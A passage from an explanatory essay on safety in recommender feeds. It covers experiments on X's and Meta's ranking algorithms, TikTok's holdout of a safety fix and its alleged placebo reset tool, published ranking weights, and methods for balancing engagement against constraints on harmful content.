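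The result suggests that toxicity may be a misleading proxy for safety in a ranking system. A platform could reduce toxicity every quarter and report steady progress on safety while making some of its users more anxious.

### Turning a whole algorithm on or off

Some harms that people attribute to feeds, such as changes in political opinion, may come more from the ranking as a whole than from any one type of post. In the largest earlier test, conducted with Meta during the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but over three months the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes.

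Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the change in both directions. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American X users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, and 4,965 completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The table gives the change in the percentage of people with each outcome, except in the second row, which gives the change in the average share of priorities that matched Republicans'.

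| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. The group that switched it off was about three times larger, so a lack of data does not explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following those accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed, so switching it off did not reverse its effects.

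This would explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since their participants had already used Meta's algorithm for years. But the two groups on X may also have differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were a minority who had rejected the default, and they may be easier to influence or may have had more to learn about what the algorithm promoted. The studies also differ in platform, year and political circumstances.

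Neither switch affected how people felt about the other party. This doesn't contradict the findings of Piccardi and colleagues, because they moved only the most hostile posts, while X's algorithm changes the whole mix of posts.

The safety concern would be that a company can move its users' opinions in either direction without their asking for it. A shift towards conservative opinions is not a harm in itself, and a safety objective that counted it as one would be partisan. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that experiments on individual users also miss how ranking changes the posts available to everyone. If creators learn which messages spread, they may produce more of them, and even people with a chronological feed will see them.

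### TikTok's holdout group

The most controversial evidence on safety and engagement comes from a 14-page internal review that TikTok wrote in March 2023, after journalists asked about teenagers' safety. The company later handed it over in litigation, and a court sealed it. Bloomberg obtained the review and reported its contents in August 2026.

According to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026), the review describes a change to the algorithm meant to break up streams of repetitive harmful content. TikTok withheld the change from a holdout group of 10% of its American users, about 15 million people. The reviewers called the decision "a delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure effects on daily active users and other core metrics. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"* reports that the test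 ran for up to a year.

In January 2022, TikTok's system randomly selected a 16-year-old boy from New York for the group. He died by suicide the following month. In the last two weeks of his life he saw 7,563 videos on the app, or about 540 a day. The reviewers found that 73% of these had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, while almost 10% did. If TikTok had removed every rule-breaking video, he would still have seen nearly 400 a day on those themes. The reviewers wrote that the safeguard against this kind of accumulation "did not take effect on this user by design".

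The review does not show what would have happened with the safeguard on. Users who had it on probably saw some distressing videos too. The senators asked for a comparison of the two groups, but TikTok has not published one. TikTok told Congress in 2023 that it did not believe using the platform had caused any user's suicide. A judge dismissed a lawsuit by the boy's parents, ruling that American law shields platforms from liability for what others post. An appeal is pending.

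TikTok says that the test was routine and that it has since refined its testing. Its spokesperson expressed sympathy for families who had lost someone, and said the company was "deeply committed" to users' safety and continued to invest in detecting and removing harmful content. A former leader in TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg such tests are common, but that this one was too large and should have excluded minors and videos about suicide. TikTok did not respond directly to those points.

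In a lawsuit, New York's attorney general also makes allegations about Algo Refresh, TikTok's tool for resetting recommendations (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). According to the complaint, during 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of people, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing, leaving them to believe they had reset their feeds. TikTok allegedly compared them with people who had the working version to see how the tool affected time on the site and advertising revenue. The complaint also quotes a product manager who objected that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that."

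According to the complaint, the wider holdout tests gave some users an experience that TikTok had made "less safe by design". TikTok confirmed in a court filing, covered in Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), that some tests keep part of its traffic on "the original experience". It denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users, and it has broadly denied New York's allegations. The company says it regularly tests new features, as most companies do, to understand how they work in the real world.

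### Why measure a safeguard at all?

To measure how much a safeguard reduces engagement, a company needs a holdout group of users who don't have it. Suppose the safeguard reduces use by 1%, and TikTok introduces it for everyone in December, when holidays raise use by 3%. Use rises by about 2%, so the safeguard appears to have made the app more popular. The holidays also affect a holdout group, so comparing it with everyone else removes the effect of the season.

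The group does not have to be very large. If minutes of use vary between people with a standard deviation *s* (as a fraction of the average), the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about

1.96 × *s* × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

where *n* people are in the holdout and *m* are not. Taking 150 million users and *s* = 1 for illustration gives these margins:

| Share of users held out | People without the safeguard | Margin of error |
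|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 million | 0.05% |
| 1% | 1.5 million | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 150,000 | 0.51% |

With these assumptions, a holdout of 150,000 people could detect a 1% loss of engagement. A holdout of 15 million helps only if the company cares about much smaller losses or wants separate results for many kinds of user. Platforms do pursue effects of a few hundredths of a percent, but that is a weak reason to withhold a safeguard from nearly 15 million more people.

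The length of a test matters too. TikTok's reviewers recommended a group below 1% and a test of seven days, noting that even 1% would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. Holding out 1.8 million people for a week instead of 15 million for a year would cut the total days people spent unprotected by a factor of more than 400, but it would also make the test much less informative. In Pandora's experiment, the effect of extra ads on listening took more than a year to develop. A week of data could miss a similarly slow response to a safeguard, as well as harm that accumulates over time.

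Leaving some users without a new feature is not always ethically objectionable, because any gradual launch does so. Companies usually test a feature on a few users before giving it to the rest, which briefly leaves almost everyone without it. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* argues that TikTok's 90/10 split instead suggests the company already had a hunch that the change was an improvement. The post then asks whether TikTok would have reversed the change if the safer feed had hurt its metrics, and the senators asked the company a similar question.

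Medical researchers may withhold a treatment when they don't know whether it works, provided that participants agree to take part and someone can stop the trial if it is doing harm. TikTok did not disclose its holdout to users, some of whom were children, and its reviewers recorded that the purpose was to measure the effect on business metrics. The alleged placebo test would be even harder to defend, because its subjects had asked for help and thought they had received it.

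The mental-health experiment, though, is a good argument for control groups in safety research. Hiding toxic posts seemed to make users more anxious and depressed, when most people would have expected it to help. The researchers would not have discovered this without a group that kept seeing the posts. A platform that never tested its safeguards could go on harming people while trying to protect them. But such a test has to measure harm, not just daily active users.

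A platform could also limit the risk to individuals by turning the safeguard on for anyone in the holdout whose feed becomes mostly distressing videos. The comparison remains fair if the analysis still counts those people as part of the holdout, but it will slightly understate the safeguard's effects because some of the holdout will have the safeguard too.

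## Combining objectives in one weighted score

A recommender may predict that someone will probably finish a video, might buy something and could report it, but it can sort videos by only one number. The usual way to get that number is a weighted score, which multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds the results:

score = *w*₁ × *p*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ × *p*ₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability of a behaviour, such as a like, or a predicted amount, such as seconds watched. Behaviour the company wants more of gets a positive weight, while reports, blocks and hides get negative ones. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of combination the most common approach in practice.

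Weights set an exchange rate between objectives. In the invented example from the start, showing the tap repair guide instead of the road-rage clips loses 40 minutes of watch time per 100 showings and gains 2.9 satisfied viewers, or about 14 minutes lost per satisfied viewer gained. The guide ranks first if the company weights a satisfied viewer as worth more than that. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

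### Twitter's 2023 weights

In March 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, along with a file listing the weights. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* both give −74 for negative feedback, such as "not interested", and −369 for a report. A like was weighted 0.5 and a reply 13.5. The reply figure is less certain than the others because NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* valued a reply at 27 retweets and a retweet at two likes, which would make the reply weight 27. Twitter changed the file soon after releasing it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, and that may explain the difference.

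Suppose the model makes these predictions about how one user would respond to two posts. The table shows each probability and what it adds to the score, using a weight of 13.5 for a reply.

| | Political argument | Holiday photo |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 4% (+0.020) | 12% (+0.060) |
| Reply | 3% (+0.405) | 1% (+0.135) |
| Negative feedback | 0.2% (−0.148) | 0.05% (−0.037) |
| Report | 0.02% (−0.074) | 0.001% (−0.004) |
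| Score | 0.203 | 0.154 |

The user is three times as likely to like the photo, but the argument wins because a reply counts for 27 likes.

Since 369 divided by 0.5 is 738, one expected report cancels 738 expected likes. The formula uses the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, so a report someone has already made does not cancel 738 of the post's likes. For a post with a 10% chance of a like, the break-even chance of a report is about 1 in 7,400. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* corrects the same confusion between predicted and actual reports in readings of X's 2026 weights, and adds that coordinated reports could still hurt a post in other ways, such as through moderation or training data.

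### What X publishes now

The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the ranking code X published in May 2026 still added up predictions for 22 actions, using weights tuned by engineers, although X said it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature". The release left out the values of those weights, according to Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. X had also released code in January, when Elon Musk promised new releases every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports.

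X published the working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. It has since changed some of them. The December figures below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

| | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 | X, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
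| Negative feedback or "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |
| Likes that cancel one "not interested" | 148 | 86 | 79 |
| Likes that cancel one report | 738 | 468 | 331 |

Between August and December, X raised the penalty for "not interested" by 29% and the weight of a like by 42%, so the penalty fell relative to a like. Someone who followed only the negative weights would have thought X was getting stricter.

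The weights are therefore public, although outsiders can't confirm that X's servers run exactly this code. Mick found that the published version is missing at least one ranking switch, which determines whether X stops counting predicted replies to posts it has labelled as fishing for replies. X labels these posts because a high weight on replies rewards authors for provoking them.

The August weights also favour replies between friends. A predicted reply normally has a weight of 5, but the weight is 20 if the post is original and the viewer and poster follow each other. This raises the post's score substantially only if the model predicts that the viewer is likely to reply.

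### Calibration, scale and multiplication

The exchange rates written in the code hold only if the predictions are calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, people like 2% of the showings for which it predicts a 2% chance of a like. If it predicts twice the true chance of a report, it doubles the penalty, so that one real expected report cancels 1,476 likes at Twitter's 2023 weights instead of 738. In the table of two posts, doubling the report predictions lowers the argument's score to 0.129 and the photo's to 0.151, which reverses their order even though the weights are unchanged. Errors can also affect only some posts. If a model overestimates reports only for posts about religion, those posts receive a larger penalty per actual report than everything else.

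The units also matter. In August, X weighted each predicted second spent on a post at 0.004, so 30 seconds added 0.12, as much as a 24% chance of a like. If an engineer switched the model's output from seconds to minutes and forgot to change the weight, time would lose almost all its influence. The Knight Institute had praised Twitter's 2023 formula for apparently leaving out such passive signals, because people linger on trashy posts that they would never share.

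Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score. In August, copying a link had a weight of 20, forty times that of a like. If 4% of viewers like a post and 0.1% copy its link, each action adds 0.02 to the score. JOPR notes that comments in X's code give rarity as one reason the weights differ, so the weights don't simply show what the company values. A term's effect on the ranking also depends on how much its predictions vary between posts, so a term that adds 0.4 to every post's score doesn't change the order.

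Some systems multiply the terms instead. YouTube did so in 2019, and so did the formula at Kuaishou that He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, set out to replace. A simple version is

score = (minutes watched)ᵃ × (chance of a like)ᵇ

where *a* and *b* take the place of weights. They set an exchange rate between percentage changes. If both equal 1, a 10% longer watch is worth as much as a 10% higher chance of a like, whether that chance is 1% or 30%.

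Multiplying predictions, unlike adding them, protects the ranking against an error that inflates a prediction by the same factor for every item. Suppose one video has a predicted watch time of 10 minutes and a 1% chance of a like, and another has 5 minutes and 3%. Multiplying gives 0.10 and 0.15, so the second video ranks higher. Adding, with a like worth 200 minutes, gives 12 and 11, so the first ranks higher. If the model then doubles the predicted chance of a like for both, the products become 0.20 and 0.30 and the order stays the same, but the sums become 14 and 17 and the order flips. The drawback of multiplying is that a prediction near zero drags down the whole score, even for a video that is excellent in every other way.

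X adds up the weighted terms in a post's score, then multiplies the total. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and reduces the scores of further posts by the same author to 62.5%, then 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%. Multiplying a negative score by 0.75 would raise it, for example from −4 to −3, so X first compresses the scores of posts whose penalties outweigh their benefits into a narrow band just above zero.

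### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case of a company changing the relative weights of its objectives began in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts that started conversations, especially among friends and family, over news and videos that people consumed passively. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but thought the time would be more valuable.

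Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal described the scheme in September 2021, using internal documents. A like earned one point. A reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned five, as did a reshare without text, and a substantial comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The documents suggest the company also had a commercial motive, because people had been commenting and posting less during 2017.

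With these weights, ten long comments add as much to a post's score as 300 likes, whether the comments are friendly or angry. According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers concluded that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism. One party in Poland told the company that it had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that a divisive article about white people had spread widely while the site's posts about animals and self-care did poorly.

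These accounts are limited evidence, because the same change was reducing publishers' traffic and political parties had an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own negativity. But the accounts agree on how authors adapted, and Facebook's researchers, who had no such reason, took the problem seriously. The researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

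The angry reaction provides a cleaner test because Facebook changed its weight separately. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post in October 2021 that Facebook cut the weight from five likes to four in 2018. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

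People clicked "angry" only about 429 million times a week in 2020, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have earned only about 3% as many points as likes. They mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts. The result also means that the old weight had not benefited the company on the measures Facebook checked.

Other fixes did involve a trade-off. Facebook had been boosting posts that it expected people to reshare in long chains, and it removed this boost for political and health content. According to internal documents, Zuckerberg was unwilling in 2020 to extend the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure Facebook had introduced to improve the feed.

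Facebook replied that people will exploit any ranking formula, and that it had a team to find and limit such problems. It also said that partisan divisions had been growing in the United States for decades before social media. The second point is true, but the charge in the documents was narrower and concerned what the new weights rewarded.

### Choosing the weights

Most companies have set weights by hand. Engineers run an A/B test of a new setting and keep it if they like the results. Jeunen and colleagues describe this process at ShareChat, an Indian social media company whose ranking combined nine predictions. The engineers first looked for weights that correlated with retention, then adjusted them over several rounds of tests. The method measures real outcomes, but it is slow because nine weights with five possible values each give almost two million combinations.

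Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of tests needed to find good weights. The company tries a few sets of weights on small groups of users and fits a statistical model that estimates the results of untried sets, along with how uncertain each estimate is. It then tests a set that looks good or about which little is known, and repeats the process. Deepak Agarwal and colleagues described such a system for LinkedIn's feed in 2018, where the metrics included clicks and job applications. They assumed that the company already knew what balance it wanted between those metrics, and the method found weights that would produce it.

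Jeunen and colleagues instead tune the weights towards a single long-term goal, such as retention. Their method has four steps:

1. Give many users slightly different, randomly chosen weights, and record what each user does.
2. Estimate how a new set of weights would have performed by giving more influence to users whose weights were close to it.
3. Subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimate.
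4. Choose the weights with the highest remaining value.

The third step is needed because the best of many estimates often looks best only by chance. The usual margin was too small, especially when few users had received weights close to the new ones. In simulations, correcting for this reduced the data needed for reliable margins by a factor of up to 60. The researchers also advise against drawing each weight uniformly from a range. With eight weights, only about one draw in six has all of them in the middle 80% of their ranges, so the company learns little about modest changes to its current settings.

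ShareChat randomised the score's weights for 4.5 million users for three weeks. Retention was too noisy to guide the choice of weights, since the margins of error allowed for increases of up to 300%. The company therefore used a learned metric, a combination of more sensitive measures chosen to detect the same effects as past A/B tests. The table shows the 95% confidence intervals from two-week tests of the resulting weights on two short-video platforms.

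| Measure | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learned metric | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |

The method improved its target on both platforms, but it clearly improved retention only on the second, where each feed had its own weights. It finds better weights for whatever goal the company chooses, so a harm that doesn't affect that goal won't influence the weights.

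Xiao Lin and colleagues at Alibaba approached the problem differently in 2019, with clicks and sales as the objectives. Their method weights the model's errors on each objective during training, and recalculates the weights as it learns. It aims for the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where improving one objective always worsens another. Let *g*₁ be the change to the model that would improve clicks fastest and *g*₂ the same for sales. On the frontier, the two pull in exactly opposite directions, so some pair of weights makes them cancel out. Before that point, the method looks for the weights that make the combined change as small as possible. For two objectives, and without further limits, the weight on clicks is

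*w* = (*g*₂ − *g*₁) · *g*₂ / |*g*₁ − *g*₂|²

and the weight on sales is 1 − *w*, provided that *w* lies between 0 and 1. If *g*₁ = (2, 0) and *g*₂ = (0, 1), then *w* = 1/5 and the combined change is (0.4, 0.8), which improves both objectives at the same rate. A fixed weight can't adapt in this way when one objective starts to dominate training.

The frontier contains many points, though, and being on it doesn't make a point the right choice. A company can favour clicks or sales by setting a minimum weight for either, train several models this way and choose among them. It still has to decide how to trade clicks against sales, but it can at least see what it would give up with each choice.

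### Replacing the formula with a model

At Kuaishou, He and colleagues replaced the hand-set formula with a neural network called EMER. The formula scored each video separately, but EMER processes the roughly 500 candidates for a request together and learns how to rank them relative to one another.

There is no record of the correct order to learn from, so the engineers combined two kinds of evidence. The first is what people did. A video that someone liked and shared should rank above one they only liked, which should rank above one that got no positive reaction. The second is the existing predictions of watching, liking, commenting and so on. EMER learns to agree with the order that each prediction would produce by itself.

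Those orders conflict, so each needs a weight during training. EMER continually updates each weight by dividing the previous model's performance on that behaviour by the current model's, which gives more weight to behaviours on which performance has fallen. If the score for comments falls from 0.70 to 0.66, for example, their weight becomes 0.70 / 0.66 = 1.06.

Compared with the formula, EMER raised time spent in the app by 1.39% in one of Kuaishou's main feeds and 1.20% in another. A measure of seven-day retention rose by 0.20% and 0.13%. Comments, follows and forwards increased in both feeds, though likes fell by 0.27% in the second. Adjusting the training weights was necessary because a version with fixed weights raised time in the app by 1.23% but reduced comments by 7.4% and forwards by 8.1%. The engineers tried many other fixed settings by hand, and none did as well as the full model.

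The engineers also had to divide each predicted chance of a reaction by the predicted watch time, because a viewer's time is limited. Suppose a viewer has 20 seconds left and the candidates are a 20-second video with an 80% chance of a reaction, a 10-second one with 70% and a 5-second one with 40%. Ranking by probability fills the time with the first video and gives 0.8 expected reactions. The two shorter videos together give 1.1 and leave five seconds over. Without the division, the model predicted reactions better than the old formula in offline tests, but forwards fell by 10.8% when it went live.

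Ranking with EMER still involves value judgements. It compares videos by the number of positive reactions each received, so a like and a share count equally, whereas in August X gave copying a link forty times the weight of a like. The engineers also chose which behaviours to include. An outsider can read X's weights and object to them, but would find it much harder to work out how much each behaviour counts relative to the others inside a neural network.

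### Why fixed weights drift

Even carefully chosen weights can produce a different balance a few months later, usually because the model has changed. A new version may predict user reports at 1.5 times the old level, or in different units, and either change alters how much reports count relative to the other objectives.

Drift can happen even if both versions are perfectly calibrated. Suppose an old model can't tell which posts are more likely to be reported, so it predicts the average, 0.01%, for every post. With Twitter's 2023 weight of −369 for reports, this subtracts 0.037 from every score and doesn't change the order. A better model might predict 0.001% for most posts and 0.1% for a few. The same weight would then subtract 0.004 from the first group and 0.37 from the second, which could decide how they rank. Similarly, better predictions of replies could push the feed towards arguments.

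People's behavior also changes. If an app makes its dislike button easier to reach, dislikes become more common, and each one is probably a weaker signal of how strongly someone objects. People who post learn what ranks well, as they did on Facebook. Jeunen and colleagues expect the best weights to change over time for reasons like these, and YouTube's engineers have measured such drift in their own system.

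A large platform may change its model every few weeks, and a careful test of new weights takes just as long, so the obvious remedy of recalibrating the predictions and retuning the weights after every major change is hard to sustain. The company also has to know what balance it is trying to restore. A weight of −369 determines how heavily reports count against an item, but it doesn't limit how many reports users will make, and some balances are impossible to reach with any set of fixed weights.

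## Maximising one objective under constraints on the others

A company that wants fewer reports can limit them directly, instead of searching for a weight that happens to produce the right number. It picks one primary objective, such as watch time, and makes it as large as possible while keeping each secondary objective above a set level. In symbols, it will

maximise *J*₁ subject to *J*ₖ ≥ *b*ₖ for *k* = 2, …, *n*

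where *J*₁ is the primary objective, the other *J*s are the secondary ones and each *b* is a floor. A ceiling on harm has the same form if *J* stands for minus the amount of harm. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, call these floors guardrails and give two reasons why YouTube uses them. Floors keep the service consistent for viewers and creators when engineers change the system. They also make experiments easier to interpret, because a gain in the primary objective may come only from letting a secondary one slip.

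### Three videos

Suppose a recommender must choose one of three videos to fill a single slot. Satisfaction here is the share of viewers who would say the video was worth their time.

| Video | Minutes watched | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 0.9 |

If the recommender has to pick one video for everybody, all three are on the Pareto frontier, because each step from A to B to C increases satisfaction but reduces minutes watched.

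A weighted score can select A or C but never B, even though neither A nor C beats B on both minutes and satisfaction. With score = minutes + *w* × satisfaction, A wins when *w* is below 10 and C wins when it is above 10. At 10, A and C tie on 13 points and B has 11. B can't win at any weight because it would need a weight above 20 to beat A and below 5 to beat C.

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with three decision policies, in which a weighted sum finds only two and misses the one with the highest value. A different score can find all three. It compares each option with the best available level of every objective and judges the option by its largest weighted shortfall. In the video example, the best levels are 10 minutes and 0.9 satisfaction. If 0.1 of satisfaction counts as much as one minute, A falls short by 6 on satisfaction, C by 6 on minutes, and B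 by 4 on each, so B wins. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) makes the more general point that linear weights are simple but can't always express what a user prefers.

The same problem can arise while a model is learning. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied models too small to do several tasks well at once. They trained 100,000 linear models to predict the torque of three robot arms, giving each model different random weights on the three errors. These models tended to be good at only one or two of the tasks. Two methods that don't use fixed weights found more balanced models, which none of the 100,000 matched. The paper's proofs cover only certain sizes of linear model, so it's unclear how often this problem affects large neural rankers.

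### A floor on the average

Now suppose the company sets a floor of 0.45 on satisfaction. If every impression has to meet it, A is out, and B is the better of the remaining two at 6 minutes. If only the average has to meet it, the company can do better by showing A 75% of the time and C 25%:

minutes = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5

satisfaction = 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.45

Mixing A with B would also reach 0.45, but with only 7 minutes. If the company accepts mixtures, it has no reason to show B at all, because showing A and C half the time each gives 7 minutes and 0.6, which is better than B on both measures. The frontier is then the straight line from A to C, and B lies below it.

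Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a system chooses at random between two models, its expected results lie on the straight line between the two models' results. Including these random mixtures removes any inward curves from the frontier, so every point on the new frontier is optimal for some set of weights on the objectives.

The weight still doesn't determine the 75/25 split, because A and C tie at 10 and any mixture of them scores the same. A system needs another rule to set the proportions. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, in the sequential decision problems it studies, a policy can reach any point between two neighbouring corners of the frontier by randomising in at most one situation. A large feed may hardly need to randomise at all, because it handles millions of requests with different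 candidates. A slightly higher weight changes the winner in only some of those requests, so the average moves in small steps.

### The price of a constraint

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to turn it back into a single score, called the Lagrangian:

*L* = *J*₁ + *λ*₂(*J*₂ − *b*₂) + … + *λ*ₙ(*J*ₙ − *b*ₙ)

Each *λ* is a Lagrange multiplier, a number of zero or more that sets the charge for falling below a floor and the credit for exceeding it. For the three videos,

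*L* = minutes + *λ* × (satisfaction − 0.45)

This is the earlier weighted score with *w* = *λ*, minus a constant that doesn't affect the order.

Any mixture that meets the floor gets a credit of zero or more, so its *L* is at least as large as its minutes. The highest *L* available is therefore an upper limit on the minutes the company can achieve, and the right *λ* is the one that makes this limit lowest. When *λ* is 5, A has the highest *L*, at 9.25. When it is 12, C does, at 9.4. The limit is lowest when *λ* is 10, where A and C tie at 8.5, exactly what the 75/25 mixture delivers. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of university lecture notes, shows more generally that the upper limit always holds (weak duality) and that in some problems the lowest limit equals the true optimum (strong duality). Strong duality fails if the company has to show everyone the same video. Its best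 choice is then B at 6 minutes, but no *λ* brings the limit below 8.5, and because of this gap weights can't select B.

The multiplier also measures how much watch time is lost when the floor rises. If the company raises the floor from 0.45 to 0.46, it has to show A 73.3% of the time instead of 75%, and watch time falls from 8.5 to 8.4 minutes. Losing 0.1 minutes for 0.01 of satisfaction is a rate of 10, which equals *λ*. This rate is the shadow price, the amount of the primary objective lost when a constraint tightens by one unit. Over 100 showings, one more satisfied viewer means ten fewer minutes of watching. The lecture notes give the example of a firm with limited raw materials, where the shadow price is the most the firm would pay for one more unit of a material.

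If the satisfaction floor were 0.25, A alone would meet it, and raising the floor to 0.26 would not reduce watch time. A constraint that doesn't change the best choice has a shadow price of zero. The shadow price can also rise with the floor. If there were a fourth video with 8 minutes of watch time and a satisfaction of 0.6, raising the floor would reduce watch time by 6.7 minutes per unit of satisfaction up to 0.6, and by 13.3 minutes per unit above that.

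A single shared weight on a constraint is enough to coordinate decisions across a whole platform. *MaRCA* (2025) uses such a weight to allocate a recommender's computing budget. For each request separately, it chooses the option with the highest expected revenue after subtracting the weighted amount of computation. Similarly, a server ranking one person's feed can help meet a floor on average satisfaction using the current weight on satisfaction, without any information about other people's feeds.

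A constraint on average satisfaction and a well-chosen weight on satisfaction can produce the same feed. If the model or the audience then changes, satisfaction can drift under the fixed weight, whereas the constraint keeps it above a floor by letting the weight change.

### What an average hides

Suppose 1,000 people watch 100 videos each, and the platform limits distressing videos to 1% of views. That allows 1,000 distressing views out of 100,000. The platform would meet this limit if each person saw one distressing video, but also if ten people saw only distressing videos and everyone else saw none.

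The second outcome is more likely than it seems, because a ranker that maximises watch time under this limit will show the distressing videos it is allowed to the people whose watch time they increase most. Those may be the people the limit was meant to protect, as one teenager's TikTok feed, where sad videos accumulated, suggests.

The same question arises with the floor on satisfaction. The platform could show every viewer A three quarters of the time, or show three quarters of its viewers only A. The averages are the same, but in the second case those viewers get a feed with a satisfaction of 0.3.

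Applying the limit to smaller units rules out some of these outcomes and leaves others:

| A 1% limit on distressing videos for | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| All views | Ten of the 1,000 people see nothing else |
| Each group, such as 100 teenagers | One teenager sees nothing else |
| Each person, over a month of 3,000 videos | Someone sees 30 in a row in one night |
| Each person, over each day of 100 videos | Someone sees one every day, however severe |

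A limit on each item would keep out the severe video in the last row but wouldn't stop mild ones from accumulating, so a platform may need several kinds of limit.

Another option is to limit the average among the worst-off users. In the case where ten people see nothing else, the most exposed 1% of users see 100 distressing videos each, while the average for all users is one. Limiting the average for that 1% to five would prevent this without a separate rule for each person. *Equity by Design?* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, called conditional value at risk, to allocate recommendations. It also sets a minimum exposure for each producer, because a minimum on the average alone could leave most producers with none.

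Smaller units require more data. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, describe a method that guarantees a limit on the expected share of unwanted videos, meaning those that people flag with "Do not recommend" or "Report". It removes every video whose score is below a cut-off, which it sets using past examples. The cut-off has to satisfy

*n*/(*n* + 1) × (average share flagged in the examples) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ limit

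where *n* is the number of examples. With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the measured share can be at most about 0.9%. With 99 examples, it has to be zero.

The guarantee applies to the average over users. De Toni and colleagues tested the method on data from Kuaishou with one cut-off for everybody. Users who often flagged videos had a large influence on the cut-off, so the system removed more videos than necessary for users who rarely flagged any. Personal cut-offs would avoid this, but only for users who supply enough data. Even among users who had flagged at least one video, 60% flagged fewer than one in 1,000.

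### A limit for one person

Some limits have to differ between people, because weight-loss videos that make one viewer ill may help another. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such limits for chatbots that recommend films and games. For films, it defines 20 sensitivities, such as gore, horror or the death of animals.

Their risk score starts from IMDb's parental guide, which rates five kinds of content from none (0) to severe (3). Each sensitivity has its own weights for the five, and the score is the weighted average severity divided by 3. Take a ghost story with mild violence and severe frightening scenes. For someone who avoids gore, violence has a weight of 1 and frightening scenes 0.3, so the risk is

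(1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3) / (3 × 1.3) = 0.49

For someone who avoids horror, the weights are reversed and the risk is 0.85. The film counts as unsafe at 0.66 or more, so the system can recommend it to the first person but not the second. Some people need to avoid something more specific, so the score rises to 1 if the website Does the Dog Die lists one of their triggers for that film.

Hao and colleagues tested this on film requests from Reddit, adding to each a sentence that stated a sensitivity. Of the top five suggestions from GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, 35.1% were unsafe for the person asking, compared with 1.2% for a much smaller open model that the researchers had trained for the task. The trained model found fewer of the films that Reddit users had recommended, with 11.1% of them in its top ten compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2. The safety test also favoured the trained model, because the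 researchers used the same risk scores to train and test it.

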